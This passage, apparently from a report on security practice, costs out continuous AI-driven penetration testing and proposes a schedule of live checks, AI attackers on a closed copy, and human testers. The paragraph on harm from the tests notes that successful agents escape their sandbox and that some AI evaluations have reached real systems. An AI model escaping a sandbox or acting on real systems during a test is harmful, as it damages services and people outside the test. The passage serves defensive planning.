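Finding faults faster helps only if someone repairs them. If the company's tests find a fault in the filter within days but engineers take another 30 days to fix it, the delay costs about $164,000 a year at 0.2 failures a year and a K of $10 million. Running the $200 tests every five days, plus the failures before they are detected, costs only $28,000 a year. Moving to daily tests would therefore reduce losses from failures much less than shutting the filter's connections until the repair is ready.

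The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a larger search, in which British government departments used frontier models to improve their defences. Leodex's *UK Government AI Hackathons Uncover 407 Vulnerabilities for $16K* puts the token bill at £13,000 for 407 flaws across nine departments, or about £32 each, excluding staff and equipment. The departments repaired every critical flaw, which is encouraging, but keeping up with continuous testing may be harder. If a company's AI tests produce 40 reports a week and its engineers can check 25, it will have nearly 200 unchecked reports after three months, and one of them may describe a flaw that exposes every customer's files.

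Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations not to rush into using AI to find software vulnerabilities. It says they still need human expertise, a process for installing fixes and an inventory of what they own, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

OpenAI has set a rule for its monitors that would also suit continuous tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a similar rule, the example company would close the package service whenever a test got through it, without waiting to find out why.

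#### Harm from the tests

Tests can also do damage. OpenAI's package service went down on 4 July because agents were sending it so many requests, and an AI tester that runs continuously could do the same to a service that customers rely on. An agent that succeeds in a sandbox test escapes the sandbox, and some AI evaluations have already reached real people and systems. The company should run its AI attackers in a closed copy of its systems, with a dummy server in place of the internet.

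Testing a copy is safer than testing the live system, but the copy may differ from it. AISI reduced this problem by giving its copy the same defences and alarms as the original, so it also learned that a basic commercial alarm system detected nothing while the agents attacked and that a more advanced one flagged some of their behaviour. Constant attacks on the live system would make its alarms less useful, because staff who see hundreds of test alerts a day may ignore a real one.

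The testing agent adds an interface of its own. It holds credentials, attack tools and a record of every weakness it has found, so an attacker would gain a lot by taking it over. It therefore belongs on the company's inventory with a high rank.

#### A schedule for the example company

Continuous AI testing is worth having, but it doesn't justify dropping the other tests. The company could combine cheap checks on the live system with rarer, more thorough attacks on a copy:

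| Test | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks, such as trying a forbidden address or another customer's file | Live system, with invented customers | Constantly, and after every change |
| AI agents that look for new routes | Closed copy | After each trigger on the list, and every two to three weeks |
| Human testers | Closed copy, then a limited test of the live system | After a major redesign, and about every four months |

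The four-month interval comes from the same formula. If the first two kinds of test catch four out of five failures promptly, the rest occur 0.04 times a year. With a $20,000 test and a K of $10 million, the cheapest interval for the human testers grows from 52 days to 115. This holds only if the testers look for failures that the automatic tests miss, so the company should give them the automatic tests' results at the start of their two weeks.
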